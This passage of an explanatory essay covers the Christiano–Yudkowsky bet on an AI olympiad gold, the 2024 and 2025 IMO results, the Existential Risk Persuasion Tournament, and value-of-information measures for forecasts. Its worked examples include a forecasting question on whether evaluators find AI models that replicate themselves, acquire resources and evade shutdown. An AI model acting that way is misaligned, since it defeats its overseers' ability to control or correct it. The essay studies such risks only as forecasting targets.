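The objection is right about what an onlooker should conclude. The likelihood ratio of 2 applies to the two published numbers, and would apply to the two theories of takeoff only if those theories had produced the numbers. If, after careful study, Christiano's theory would have led to 15% and Yudkowsky's to 16%, a gold medal would favor Yudkowsky's theory by a factor of only 1.07.

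### The silver standard of 2024

In July 2024, Google DeepMind announced that two of its systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, had solved four of that year's six problems. They scored 28 points, enough for a silver medal. People had first translated the problems into a formal mathematical language. According to DeepMind, as quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, one solution came within minutes, but others took as long as three days.

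Yudkowsky earned nothing from this result under the terms of the bet. Christiano had written in 2022 that a bronze or silver medal was much more likely than gold, at perhaps 20%, and that he would not count one as a win for Yudkowsky. The systems had also run well past the contest's time limit.

The result did not refute the 4% forecast either, although AlphaProof solved problem 6. The systems had not solved problem 3, which counted as the hardest under Christiano's rule because it was combinatorics and problem 6 was algebra.

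Observers disagreed about what should count. Some complained that the formal version of problem 6 contained the answer, leaving DeepMind's system only to prove it. A mathematician who assessed the solutions for DeepMind explained that the system had generated several hundred guesses at the answer and narrowed them down itself.

Another argument took place on Manifold, a play-money prediction market where a user had opened a market on the bet. One trader thought that a model released in early 2025 should count if it won gold on the 2024 problems without having seen them. Others replied that the model had not existed before the 2024 contest. Christiano said that he would now judge the bet only by the 2025 olympiad, and that he expected Yudkowsky to agree.

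### Christiano's standard for settling the bet

Before the 2025 contest, Christiano set out a detailed standard in the discussion of the market, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. He would concede if there was a credible public announcement that an AI built before 15 July 2025 had solved enough of that year's problems to win gold. His main conditions were:

- the AI could write its proofs in ordinary or formal language, but had to find for itself any answer that a problem asked for;
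- it could produce many candidate proofs, but had to settle on one to submit for each problem;
- only fully correct solutions counted;
- it had four and a half hours for each day's problems;
- its developers could not adjust it after seeing the problems, or make a hundred full attempts and report the best;
- a company could grade its own AI's proofs, as long as its conclusion looked defensible to Christiano.

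The standard also dealt with the phrase "by end of 2025". On a looser reading, developers could keep attempting the 2025 problems until December. Christiano thought he would have given success on that reading a 10% chance, which would have reduced Yudkowsky's possible gain to log₂ (16 ÷ 10), or about 0.68 bits. He wrote that if Yudkowsky claimed victory based on a late attempt, the two of them hadn't been predicting the same event. He asked Yudkowsky how he would judge the bet.

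The market itself had a simpler rule. It would resolve to yes if either man acknowledged that an AI had succeeded.

### Gold in July 2025

OpenAI announced on the weekend after the 2025 closing ceremony that an experimental language model had solved problems 1 to 5 and scored 35 points, exactly the threshold for gold. The following Monday, Google DeepMind announced the same score on the same five problems for an advanced version of Gemini. Neither system solved problem 6.

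| | DeepMind, 2024 | OpenAI, 2025 | DeepMind, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems solved | 4 of 6 | 5 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Points | 28 | 35 | 35 |
| Form of the problems | Translated by hand | Official wording | Official wording |
| Time | Up to three days | Two sessions of 4.5 hours | Within the 4.5-hour limit |
| Graders in 2025 | – | Three former IMO medalists | IMO coordinators |

Of the results in the 2025 columns, only DeepMind's had official grading. Mowshowitz quotes the IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, confirming the score and calling the solutions clear and precise. OpenAI had not arranged official grading. According to its announcement, reprinted in the forum thread *OpenAI Claims IMO Gold Medal* (2025), three former medalists graded each proof independently and then agreed on the scores.

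The mathematician Terence Tao declined to comment on any self-reported AI result whose method a company had not disclosed in advance. He pointed out that students could do far better if a team leader let them work together, submitted only their best answers, or quietly withdrew them when they failed. This is a good reason to be careful when comparing AI systems with students or with each other.

It matters less for the bet, because Christiano had already agreed to accept a company's own grading and to let a system choose among its own attempts. DeepMind's result would have been enough without OpenAI's. Still, Dolinar's statement covers only the score and the proofs, and we mostly have the companies' own accounts for the time limit.

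OpenAI's announcement surprised traders. The market had once stood at about 85%, but it fell as months passed without news of a successful attempt, and it was at about 40% or lower before the announcement. It then jumped to 93%. A commenter under Christiano's original post later reported that the market had resolved to yes, "with Paul confirming". If so, Christiano in effect conceded the bet, since he had proposed using the same event to settle both the bet and the market. The comment does not mention any claim of victory by Yudkowsky, but the market could resolve without one.

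Mowshowitz thought the outcome was not entirely clear-cut, because Christiano had mostly doubted that an AI would solve the hardest problem, and none solved problem 6, the hardest of 2025 under Christiano's rule. But Christiano's separate forecast about gold failed. Christiano could not be scored against Yudkowsky on the hardest problem, because Yudkowsky never gave a probability for it. Even if Yudkowsky had said 8%, Christiano would have gained only log₂(96 ÷ 92), or about 0.06 bits.

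### An easy year with one very hard problem

Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks the development of AI, argues in *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) that the medals revealed little about AI progress in mathematics. The argument depends on difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the US team, whose scale runs from 5 for a very easy olympiad problem to 50 for a "brutal" one.

An olympiad usually has two easy, two medium and two hard problems. In 2025 Chen rated the difficulty of the first five problems at 5, 20, 25, 15 and 15, and the sixth at 50. Only one other olympiad since 2000 had five problems rated 25 or below, and only two other problems in that time were rated 50. Any system that could reliably solve medium problems would therefore win gold, and a much better system might score no higher.

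Earlier systems were close to that level. In May 2025, Google announced that a version of Gemini had solved a problem rated 30 from a US national contest. AlphaProof had solved one rated 40 at the 2024 olympiad. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was already available to the public, solved the 2025 problem rated 25 when evaluators allowed it four tries, and earned substantial partial credit on the two rated 15.

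Epoch AI also read the winning proofs and found little that looked creative. Problem 3 can be solved by trying the obvious substitutions, which the models did. Problem 1 was the easiest for people, who can see in a picture that removing one line leaves a smaller version of the same puzzle. The models needed paragraphs of algebra to reach that conclusion. No language model found the right final answer to problem 6.

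The piece does credit the models with an advance in reliability. They had one submission per problem and produced five proofs without a logical gap. No program can check a proof written in ordinary language, so the proofs had to satisfy expert readers.

The more surprising part of the result was that two language models solved problem 3. Before the contest, Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities* (2025) gave AlphaProof, the specialized system, a 70% chance of gold, mostly because it might get a favorable set of problems. The article gave only a 5% chance that a language model would either solve problem 3 or 6 or find a creative solution. Problem 3 was unusually easy for its position, but Greg Burnham, who wrote the article, acknowledged that he hadn't expected language models to improve at proofs so soon.

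Christiano had made a similar mistake about which kind of system might win gold. He had mainly worried that a traditional theorem prover would do it in a year when the threshold was low. He had thought it very unlikely that a language model could solve hard, unusual combinatorics problems, and the models did fail to solve the one such problem in 2025.

Yudkowsky still earns his bit despite Epoch AI's argument, because the bet was about what he and Christiano expected in February 2022. Epoch AI judged the medal against what people knew about AI in the spring of 2025, when gold was already within reach. Much of the news about AI progress had arrived between those dates, and Christiano wrote before the contest that public progress in mathematics had been near the 90th percentile of what he expected. But the easy exam does weaken the bet as a test, because the same models might have missed gold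 on a harder set of problems, and Christiano would then have won.

### What a gold medal changed

Christiano wrote in 2022 that if an AI won a gold medal, he would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to about 40%, and his probability of a hard (abrupt) takeoff from 30% to about 50%.

The first change moves the odds from 1:3 to 2:3, a likelihood ratio of 2, so Christiano must have thought gold about twice as likely in a world headed for transformative AI by 2040 as in one that was not. The second change implies a ratio of about 2.3. Since he thought gold unlikely, a failure to win it should have changed his estimates much less. Given his 8% chance of gold, the same figures imply that his two probabilities would have fallen only to about 24% and 28%.

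He also said that he would change his mind somewhat less if an AI won gold in only some of the years and did not solve the hardest problems. That is what happened, so by his own rule the increases should be smaller than those to 40% and 50%. Mowshowitz said in 2025 that many people were already far above 40% for 2040 anyway.

Christiano thought that people understood AI well enough in 2022 for a gold medal to be a reasonable thing to be surprised by. If one came, he would conclude that his error bars were too narrow. Other forecasters made larger errors. Alexander Wei, who announced OpenAI's result, had predicted in 2021 that AI would score 30% by July 2025 on MATH, the easier benchmark that Christiano and Yudkowsky had also considered for a bet.

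The evidence on abruptness is harder to interpret. Christiano expected a gold medal to suggest that engineering effort and social factors, rather than steadily larger models, determine the pace of takeoff. But in the same post he said the bet had little bearing on whether progress is continuous in crowded fields, because few people had invested in theorem proving. The bet also didn't test his expectation that people would invest heavily in economically important areas before AI transforms the world.

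By 2025 theorem proving was no longer neglected, and the gold medal could fit a smooth trend. Wei placed it in a sequence of tests that take top human solvers about 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 minutes per problem, and AI had mastered each in turn. Someone who extrapolated that sequence might have expected gold at about the right time without expecting a sudden jump. AI's progress from silver to gold in a year is therefore stronger evidence for earlier dates for powerful AI than for Yudkowsky's account of how such AI will arrive.

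Christiano listed no change in his views on alignment or in his probability of catastrophe. A correct proof about whole numbers is very little evidence about what goals a more powerful system would have. Suppose a skeptic of AI risk in 2022 had expected AI to be brilliant at mathematics and perfectly controllable, and had given gold a 50% chance. The skeptic would have scored about 2.6 bits better than Christiano and 1.6 bits better than Yudkowsky, while disagreeing with both of them about the danger.

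## The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 2022, and its scoring in 2025

The olympiad bet compared two people on one question. In June 2022, four months after Christiano published its terms, the Forecasting Research Institute began a much larger comparison, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Until the end of October, 169 people forecast the dangers from AI, nuclear weapons, disease and climate change, and tried to persuade one another. They also made dozens of shorter-term forecasts. The participants who worried most about AI made much the same near-term forecasts as those who worried least.

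### How the tournament worked

Roughly half of the participants were superforecasters, and the rest were experts in fields that bear on existential risk. The tournament's report lists 80 experts, which leaves 89 superforecasters. A summary by the institute and the researcher Rose Hadshar reverses the two numbers. Of the experts, 32 specialized in AI, 12 in biological risks, 12 in nuclear risks and 9 in climate, and the other 15 studied long-run risks in general.

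The 2022 call for participants, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, announced questions with horizons of less than three years, ten years, and 30 years or more. There were 59 numbered questions. Many covered several dates, such as 2030, 2050 and 2100, which is probably why the institute now counts 172.

The tournament had four stages. Participants first made private forecasts and wrote down their reasons. They then joined teams, discussed each other's reasoning and revised their forecasts. In the later stages, superforecasters and experts argued with each other. One participant recalled that this exchange began only after months of work, when participants no longer had to post in the discussions. All forecasts became final on 31 October.

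The institute rewarded accurate forecasts and gave prizes for good written reasoning, so participants could gain by improving other people's forecasts as well as their own.

### Paying for forecasts about 2100

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock argued in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) that ordinary forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk because organizers can reward accuracy only once they know the answers. Feedback comes slowly, and near-term events that stand in well for the distant ones are hard to find. Extinction adds the difficulty that Yudkowsky faced in 2021, since nobody could collect a reward for predicting it.

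As the blogger Scott Alexander explains in *The Extinction Tournament*, most of the money went instead to participants who persuaded others with their arguments, correctly forecast intermediate events such as a small pandemic or a limited nuclear exchange, or correctly guessed what other people would forecast.

In reciprocal scoring, participants give their own probability of, say, extinction by 2100, and are also paid to predict the probabilities that other participants will give. The organizers can score these predictions as soon as all the forecasts are in, whereas nobody can score the extinction forecasts themselves this century. The idea is that if you expect the others to weigh the evidence carefully, the best way to predict their answers is to weigh the same evidence carefully yourself.

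The method does not reward someone for being right when the group is wrong. A participant who believes the risk is 20% but knows the others will say 1% earns the reward by predicting 1%.

According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the participants who were best at predicting others' forecasts gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every source. Among superforecasters in the top fifth on this measure, the median probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.088%, compared with 0.38% among all superforecasters.

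This could mean that better judges see less danger. People who score well on this measure also tend to be more accurate about short-range events, which gives that reading some support. But the result could also come from people assuming that others think as they do. If the group's median is 0.4% and everyone predicts that the others will agree with them, someone who believes 0.3% will score well and someone who believes 20% will score badly, whichever of them is right about AI. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, did find that strong proponents of AI risk overestimated other people's long-range forecasts of it.

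### Four months of argument

The tournament asked about extinction and about catastrophe, meaning a disaster that kills a large part of humanity. It did not ask about existential catastrophe, so a future in which people survive but permanently lose control to AI counted as neither. A member of the project thought the organizers had probably chosen extinction and catastrophe because they are easier to define in measurable terms.

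The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, about eight times the median superforecaster's 0.38%. The median superforecaster gave a 2.13% chance of a catastrophe caused by AI by 2100, roughly half the 4% for one caused by nuclear weapons. The median expert put the chance of catastrophe from any cause at 20% and extinction at 6%, while the median superforecaster put them at 9% and 1%. The two groups were furthest apart, in percentage points, on AI and closest on nuclear war.

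Different expectations about when powerful AI will arrive explain only part of the gap. In a separate survey, the superforecasters' median probability of extinction from AI was 0.225%, or 1% assuming that artificial general intelligence or similarly transformative AI arrives by 2070. Even the higher figure is a third of the 3% that the AI experts gave without that assumption.

Few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants. Karger and colleagues report that neither side materially changed the other's views. One question in the tournament's report is why people who were paid to persuade each other did not converge after millions of words of debate.

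Participants on both sides attributed the disagreement to the other side's poor understanding of AI. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who thought that AI could soon become very powerful, wrote that many of his fellow superforecasters suspected the recent progress was hype of the kind that had led to disappointment before. He could not get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed. His main success was with someone who doubted that an AI could understand causality. He directed that person to the work of the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Another participant made the opposite complaint, that most of the concerned camp had only a surface understanding of machine learning and had not engaged with serious criticism of their views.

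Karger and colleagues suggest a more general reason for the lack of movement. Participants may have looked for evidence that confirmed what they already believed instead of weighing the evidence impartially, and may have done so more freely on questions where no result would embarrass them. In support, Karger and colleagues point out that strong proponents of AI risk made extreme long-range forecasts but not extreme short-range ones.

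That pattern is weak support, because sincere and careful forecasters could produce it too. Someone who thinks AI becomes dangerous only when it far exceeds human abilities has no reason to predict anything extreme for 2024.

The disagreement about risk also only partly carried over to what the groups thought should be done. In surveys before and after the tournament, both groups gave AI the largest share when asked to divide an extra $10,000, and the time of 100 new researchers, among the risks. When asked to divide $50 billion in a world that spent nothing on preventing catastrophes, the superforecasters put nuclear risk first and AI second in the later survey. They may have thought that AI deserved less money than nuclear risk overall but was more neglected at the time.

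### Agreement on 45 shorter-run indicators

Besides comparing experts with superforecasters, the Forecasting Research Institute compared the forecasters most concerned about AI with those least concerned. Extinction from AI was the largest long-run disagreement in the tournament, yet on 45 shorter-run indicators the institute found "surprisingly high levels of agreement" between the two groups.

Whether a participant was an expert or a superforecaster is only a rough guide to how concerned they were about AI. McCluskey, for example, was a superforecaster who argued for taking AI more seriously. Experts and superforecasters can therefore differ on a question where the most and least concerned participants agree.

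The agreement is less surprising on questions unrelated to AI. The tournament's shorter-run questions included the price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, the amount of carbon dioxide that machines capture from the air, and the number of deadly public health emergencies. The tournament had only 59 questions to cover every risk, so many of the 45 indicators probably had little to do with AI. Agreement about AI benchmarks or spending is more informative, since one might expect people who fear AI to predict faster progress.

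Forecasters who largely agree may still differ slightly, but under the scoring formula these differences add up to little, even over many questions. Suppose that on each of 45 unrelated questions the concerned forecaster says 60%, the skeptic says 50%, and 60% is exactly right. The concerned forecaster gains on average about 0.03 bits per question over the skeptic, or 1.3 bits from all 45. If the concerned forecaster instead says 55% and is exactly right, the total falls to about 0.3 bits.

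Forecasts of AI catastrophe and extinction were no better as a near-term test. The superforecasters' median probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030 was 0.01%, and of extinction 0.0001%, or one in a million. A much more worried forecaster might have put catastrophe at 1%. If no catastrophe occurs by 2030, the superforecasters' logarithmic score will be only about 0.014 bits better than that forecaster's.

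Experts and superforecasters did differ clearly on some questions. One was whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists. The experts gave this 9% and the superforecasters 1%. If he does, the experts outscore the superforecasters by log₂ (9 ÷ 1), or about 3.2 bits. If he does not, the superforecasters outscore the experts by log₂ (99 ÷ 91), or about 0.12 bits. Another question was how much the most expensive AI training run would cost by 2024. The median expert said $65 million and the median superforecaster $35 million. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, probably cost about $60 million to train, though that estimate is uncertain.

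Both gaps concern the speed of AI progress rather than its danger.

### The first 38 results

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved, and the institute published a report on them, *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. The questions covered bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and AI progress.

The experts and the superforecasters were about equally accurate. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, only 0.18 standard deviations separated the most accurate group of participants from the least accurate, and the differences were not statistically significant. A comparison sample of educated members of the public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, at the 3rd percentile.

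Individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting that nothing will change and the other that the current trend will continue. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. The medians may have done slightly better than the no-change rule, but there was no sign that they beat the trend rule.

The simple rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen, or quantities that move slowly. Such questions also make it hard to tell forecasters apart. If one person gives an attack a 1% chance and another gives it 3%, and no attack comes, the first scores about 0.03 bits better than the second. Equal scores on such questions may mean that the groups are equally skilled, or only that the questions were easy to get roughly right.

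AI was the exception to the slow pace of events. The institute compared the probabilities each group had given to four results that later occurred. MATH is the benchmark of competition problems that Christiano and Yudkowsky considered. MMLU tests knowledge of many academic subjects with multiple-choice questions, and QuALITY tests understanding of long texts. The last column gives the bits of credit, calculated from the institute's figures.

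| Result | Experts | Superforecasters | Bits gained by experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% | 1.2 |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% | 1.8 |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% | 1.1 |
| Gold at the 2025 olympiad | 8.6% | 2.3% | 1.9 |
| Average probability, total bits | 24.6% | 9.7% | 6.0 |

Christiano's 8% for an olympiad gold was close to the experts' figure, and Yudkowsky's 16% was about seven times the superforecasters'.

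Both groups instead overestimated progress in climate technology, the experts by more. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines captured 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year. The superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million.

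In both fields, the experts expected faster technical progress than the superforecasters did. The experts' forecasts were more accurate on AI, where progress was fast, and less accurate on climate technology, where it was slow. The AI experts may have known something that the superforecasters did not. Or specialists may just tend to be hopeful about the technology they study, which happened to make their forecasts more accurate for AI.

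### A surprise to both camps

Neither group gave any of the four AI results more than a 50% chance, which is a reason to have less confidence in both groups' views on how quickly AI improves. But this alone does not favor either group, because how much credit one earns over the other depends on the ratio between the probabilities they gave, even if both were low.

The results favor the experts over the superforecasters as forecasters of AI progress, because the experts gave them higher probabilities overall. If we treat the four results as a single test and take the average, the experts gain 1.5 bits, which multiplies their weight relative to the superforecasters by about 2.8. Using the six-bit total would multiply it by 64, which is far too much because all four results depended on the same improvement in AI models. Someone who had learned in 2022 how good models would be at MATH would have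 raised their forecasts for the other three as well.

Weighting the two groups equally puts the probability of extinction from AI at about 1.7%, halfway between 0.38% and 3%. Giving the experts 2.8 times as much weight raises this to about 2.3%. That adjustment makes sense only if people who forecast benchmark scores well are also better judges of whether AI will kill everyone, and the tournament allowed the institute to look for a link of that kind.

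The institute divided participants into four groups by their accuracy on the resolved questions and compared the groups' estimates of risk by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and estimates of the various long-term risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

This result may not hold for the AI questions alone, because the accuracy scores appear to combine all the resolved questions. A forecaster who was right about AI and wrong about hydrogen could end up with an average score, so the combined scores could hide a link between risk estimates and accuracy on AI. Even if such a link existed, it would be hard to establish with so few AI questions, all tied to the same trend.

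Fast progress can prove a forecast of slow progress wrong before its deadline, but a forecast of fast progress can't be proved wrong until the deadline passes. A reader of the tournament's results made this point in 2023 about the cost of training runs, which the superforecasters already seemed to have underestimated. The questions that resolve first may therefore make the slower forecasts look worse than they will over the whole set. This doesn't excuse the superforecasters' low probabilities for the four AI results, since those questions had already resolved.

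### Who the experts were

The institute recruited experts by contacting organizations that work on existential risk, university departments and research laboratories, and by advertising on blogs and Twitter, so they were not a random sample of people who know about AI. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a movement concerned with doing the most good in which worry about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. In the previous year, 44% of the experts had spent more than 200 hours working directly on causes related to existential risk, compared with 11% of the superforecasters.

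Critics are probably right that the experts' 3% estimate is higher than AI specialists in general would give. The Forecasting Research Institute warned that the people who signed up were not representative of experts in their fields. Attrition may have made the problem worse. A commenter on the institute's announcement noted that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, and suspected that the experts who stayed were unusually open to strange ideas, including the idea that AI might end the world.

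The criticism matters less for the comparison on 45 indicators. That comparison needs both people who are very worried about AI and people who are not, and recruiting from circles where the worry is common helps find the worried ones. Recruiting this way would make the comparison misleading only if worried people outside those circles make different near-term forecasts. They may, since people who read the same blogs and reports probably also share expectations about the next few years.

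Some participants doubted the superforecasters instead. One said the organizers had counted him as a superforecaster although he was not one. Another saw a forecaster give an event a higher probability by 2030 than by 2050, which cannot be right, and a third met similarly baffling answers. A few absurd answers do not change a median much, and the participants' large lead over the public sample shows that most of them took the work seriously. But these reports are a reason not to assume that every superforecaster in the tournament was careful.

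Both groups may also have relied on numbers the organizers gave them. The background material on AI risk listed seven earlier estimates, four of which were exactly 5%. In a related survey, the public's median estimate of extinction risk fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million when the question used odds instead of percentages and gave different examples. An employee of the institute, speaking personally, thought the tournament's participants were less susceptible to such effects, because most experts already had considered views and superforecasters are used to probabilities. That is reasonable, but the tournament did not test it. Even an effect a thousandth as large would change participants' estimates by a factor of several hundred, far more than the gap between the two groups.

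### Effort and incentives

Participants could not win money by being right about extinction, and the rewards offered instead did not keep everyone working. One participant spent about 90 minutes on a single early forecast about pandemics. He usually waited more than a week for his team's comments, and by then he had forgotten his reasoning. Another said only about a third of his group took part in the discussion. McCluskey thought the arguments mostly stopped being productive after a couple of weeks, although the persuasion stages lasted nearly three months.

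Weak effort could explain why participants did not change their minds, but it explains their near-term agreement less well. Participants who put little thought into a question might all copy the current trend, so their forecasts would agree whatever they believed about AI. But they would also have had little reason to stick to their views on extinction, as participants did. The institute's 2023 adversarial collaboration, in which a much smaller group worked together more closely, again found only modest near-term differences on most questions.

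### Forecasts from before ChatGPT

Participants stopped updating their forecasts in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT and several months before GPT-4, so the median risk forecasts reflect opinion at that time. One participant, who gave a 22% chance of extinction from AI during the tournament, later said he would put it in the 30s. Other participants' estimates may have changed as much or not at all.

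The early date makes the forecasts more useful for judging foresight. Forecasts made in 2023 would have reflected much of the news about language models, and nearly everyone would have given higher probabilities to the benchmark results. Comparing the groups' forecasts from October 2022 shows who expected that progress before it became obvious.

The tournament's 2022 date is a greater weakness for the finding on the 45 indicators. People who disagree about the danger of AI may make similar near-term predictions while it is a specialist topic, then different ones once it starts to affect jobs, laws and elections. The tournament alone cannot rule this out.

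### Whether the tournament could have found a difference

Another objection is that the tournament was too small to detect a link between accuracy and beliefs about risk. Even with scores for all 169 participants, chance alone would produce a correlation stronger than about 0.15, positive or negative, roughly one time in twenty. Luck in the scores also makes a real link look weaker. If luck accounted for three quarters of the variance in accuracy, a true correlation of 0.3 between skill and risk estimates would appear in the data as only about 0.15 (0.3 × √0.25), which is barely distinguishable from zero.

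The near-zero correlations are therefore evidence against a strong link between near-term accuracy and risk estimates, but a modest link could have gone undetected. The Forecasting Research Institute concludes that short-term accuracy has so far provided limited evidence about whose long-term estimates are most credible. It plans to repeat the analysis when the next set of questions resolves in 2030. Those questions include research spending by the US computer industry, labor force participation in rich countries, and the share of the US economy that comes from software and information services.

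Outside reviewers also wanted more statistics. The Unjournal, which publishes evaluations of research, commissioned reviews of the tournament's report, including *Evaluation 1 of "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2024). After the journal version came out, The Unjournal used Claude, Anthropic's language model, to compare it with the earlier report and the evaluators' suggestions. In Claude's assessment, some changes seemed to reflect the evaluators' comments, but the article had not met several larger requests, including one for further statistical measures and inference. The Unjournal cautioned that the evaluators or Claude might be mistaken.

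More data and better statistics would help only if the questions bear on what the two camps disagree about. McCluskey thought too few of them did. He would have preferred to focus on when artificial general intelligence would become dangerous if people failed to align it, and how suddenly it would go from human to superhuman ability. He recognized that this would have meant ignoring the vast majority of the 59 questions during the months of persuasion.

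## Measuring how much a question would change minds

For the 2023 study that followed the tournament, Rosenberg and colleagues asked participants to help propose questions and built two measures to choose among about 250 ideas. The value of information (VOI) is how much a person expects the answer to a question to change their own estimate of the risk. The value of discrimination (VOD) is how much the answer should shrink the gap between two people's estimates.

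### Conditional forecasts and the coherence rule

Both measures start from conditional forecasts, which are the probabilities someone would give to one event if they knew that another had happened. Let U be an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100, and C an event that may happen by 2030. P(U) is a person's current estimate of the probability of U, P(U|C) is their estimate if C happens, and P(U|not C) is their estimate if it does not.

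The conditional forecasts, weighted by the chance of each answer, must average to the present estimate:

P(U) = P(C) × P(U|C) + P(not C) × P(U|not C)

Under the coherence rule, someone who expects future news to raise their estimate on balance should raise it now. One skeptic in the study had put the risk at one in 100 million, but also saw about a 50% chance of changing that forecast within seven years, almost certainly upward. Partway through the study, they concluded from this that the forecast was too low and multiplied it by ten.

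The rule also saved work. Rosenberg and colleagues asked participants only for P(C) and P(U|C), and calculated the remaining number:

P(U|not C) = (P(U) − P(C) × P(U|C)) ÷ P(not C)

Some answers are inconsistent, which makes it impossible to measure how much a question would change the forecaster's mind. For example, a skeptic might put the risk at 0.1%, give an event a 5% chance, and say the risk would be 3% if the event happened. The last two numbers imply an overall risk of at least 0.15%, because 5% of 3% is 0.15%.

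Group medians do not have to follow the rule, because each median may come from a different person. On a quick version of the question about AI models replicating themselves and evading shutdown, the concerned group's median estimate of catastrophe was 20% if the answer was yes and 12% if it was no. Both were below the group's median of 25% at the start of the study. Rosenberg and colleagues therefore calculated VOI for each person and took the median of the results.

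A conditional forecast also doesn't show what the event would cause, because an event can be evidence of lower risk without reducing the risk. For example, one concerned participant said that a year of economic growth above 15% would lower their estimate to perhaps 25%, because they thought such growth would mean that very capable AI existed and had not killed everyone that year.

### Value of information

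The simplest way to measure a change of mind is to count percentage points. Rosenberg and colleagues chose a logarithmic measure instead, because they thought a move from 0.1% to 0.2% often matters more than a move from 15% to 18%. It uses a quantity called the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

KL(q‖p) = q × log (q ÷ p) + (1 − q) × log ((1 − q) ÷ (1 − p))

If q is the right probability, this is the average credit that a forecaster who says q earns over one who says p. Carol's average gain of 0.28 bits over Dan, in the earlier example, is KL(60%‖30%). For VOI, the two forecasters are the same person after and before learning the answer:

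VOI = P(C) × KL(P(U|C)‖P(U)) + P(not C) × KL(P(U|not C)‖P(U))

The published scores match logarithms to base 10. Base 2 gives the same quantity in bits.

The most useful thing anyone could learn is whether the catastrophe will happen. Someone who could ask an infallible oracle would gain, on average:

maximum VOI = P(U) × log (1 ÷ P(U)) + (1 − P(U)) × log (1 ÷ (1 − P(U)))

Dividing a question's VOI by this maximum gives the share of the person's uncertainty that they expect the answer to remove. The division matters a great deal for skeptics, whose maximum is small because they are already nearly certain. By the Kullback–Leibler measure alone, a move from 0.1% to 0.2% is worth about 0.0006 bits and a move from 15% to 18% about 0.005 bits, so the second counts for more. As shares of the maximum, the moves are worth 4.9% and 0.8%, so the measure agrees with the researchers' intuition only after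 the division.

Rosenberg and colleagues give two illustrations, one for each camp. The last five rows of the table follow from the formulas.

| | Concerned person | Skeptic |
|---|---|---|
| Present estimate of the risk | 25% | 1% |
| Chance of the event | 20% | 20% |
| Estimate if it happens | 6.2% | 3.37% |
| Estimate if it does not | 29.7% | 0.41% |
| Move if it happens | down 18.8 points | up 2.37 points |
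| Move if it does not | up 4.7 points | down 0.59 points |
| VOI | 0.042 bits | 0.0077 bits |
| Maximum VOI | 0.81 bits | 0.081 bits |
| Share of maximum | 5.2% | 9.5% |

Both people's forecasts are coherent, because the probabilities they would hold after each answer average out to the ones they hold now. For the concerned person, 20% × 6.2% + 80% × 29.7% = 25%. For the skeptic, 20% × 3.37% + 80% × 0.41% = 1.002%, which differs from 1% only because of rounding. The two answers would move each person in opposite directions, and these moves cancel on average because the less likely answer causes the larger one. Ignoring direction, the concerned person expects to move about 7.5 percentage points and the skeptic about 0.95.

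The concerned person's question provides more than five times as many bits of information as the skeptic's, but the skeptic's question removes a larger share of the skeptic's uncertainty. Rosenberg and colleagues chose these numbers to match their results for each participant's most informative question. The median share of uncertainty removed by that question was 5.29% among the concerned and 9.53% among the skeptics. So for at least half of each group, even the best question in the set would leave about 90% or more of their uncertainty.

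### Value of discrimination

VOD compares two people's disagreement now with the disagreement they can expect after the answer. To measure disagreement between estimates a and b, Rosenberg and colleagues add the Kullback–Leibler divergence in both directions:

D(a, b) = KL(a‖b) + KL(b‖a)

This is what each person would gain by adopting the other's estimate if the other is right, added together. Then:

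VOD = D now − (w × D if C happens + (1 − w) × D if it does not)

The weight w is a compromise between the two people's forecasts of the event. It is the square root of the product of their odds, converted back to a probability. VOD divided by the present disagreement is the share of that disagreement that the answer is expected to remove.

A skeptic in the study, under the alias Blake, gave a 15% chance that evaluators would find that AI models can replicate themselves, acquire resources and evade shutdown. A concerned participant, under the alias Yael, gave a 31.5% chance.

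| | Blake's risk estimate | Yael's risk estimate | Gap in points | D in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 | 1.64 |
| If evaluators find this | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 | 2.31 |
| If they do not | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 | 1.33 |

Blake's odds are 0.176 and Yael's are 0.460. The square root of their product is 0.285, so the compromise chance is 22.2%. The expected disagreement is 0.222 × 2.31 + 0.778 × 1.33, or about 1.55 bits. VOD is the present disagreement minus the expected disagreement, which is 0.087 bits, or about 5.3% of the present disagreement. Rosenberg and colleagues take the same percentage of the 22.7-point gap and report a reduction of 1.2 percentage points. Weighting the two later gaps directly gives a reduction of about 1.0 point.

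Blake's view would hardly change whether the answer is yes or no. A yes would push Blake and Yael further apart. They can expect to end up closer only because a no is more likely and would reassure Yael.

The result also depends on the compromise chance, which neither Yael nor Blake believes. After the answer, the gap will average 22.7 points, the same as now, if Yael's 31.5% is right, and 20.9 points if Blake's 15% is right. So VOD is best read as what an onlooker who trusts both people equally should expect.

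### Why an informative question can widen the gap

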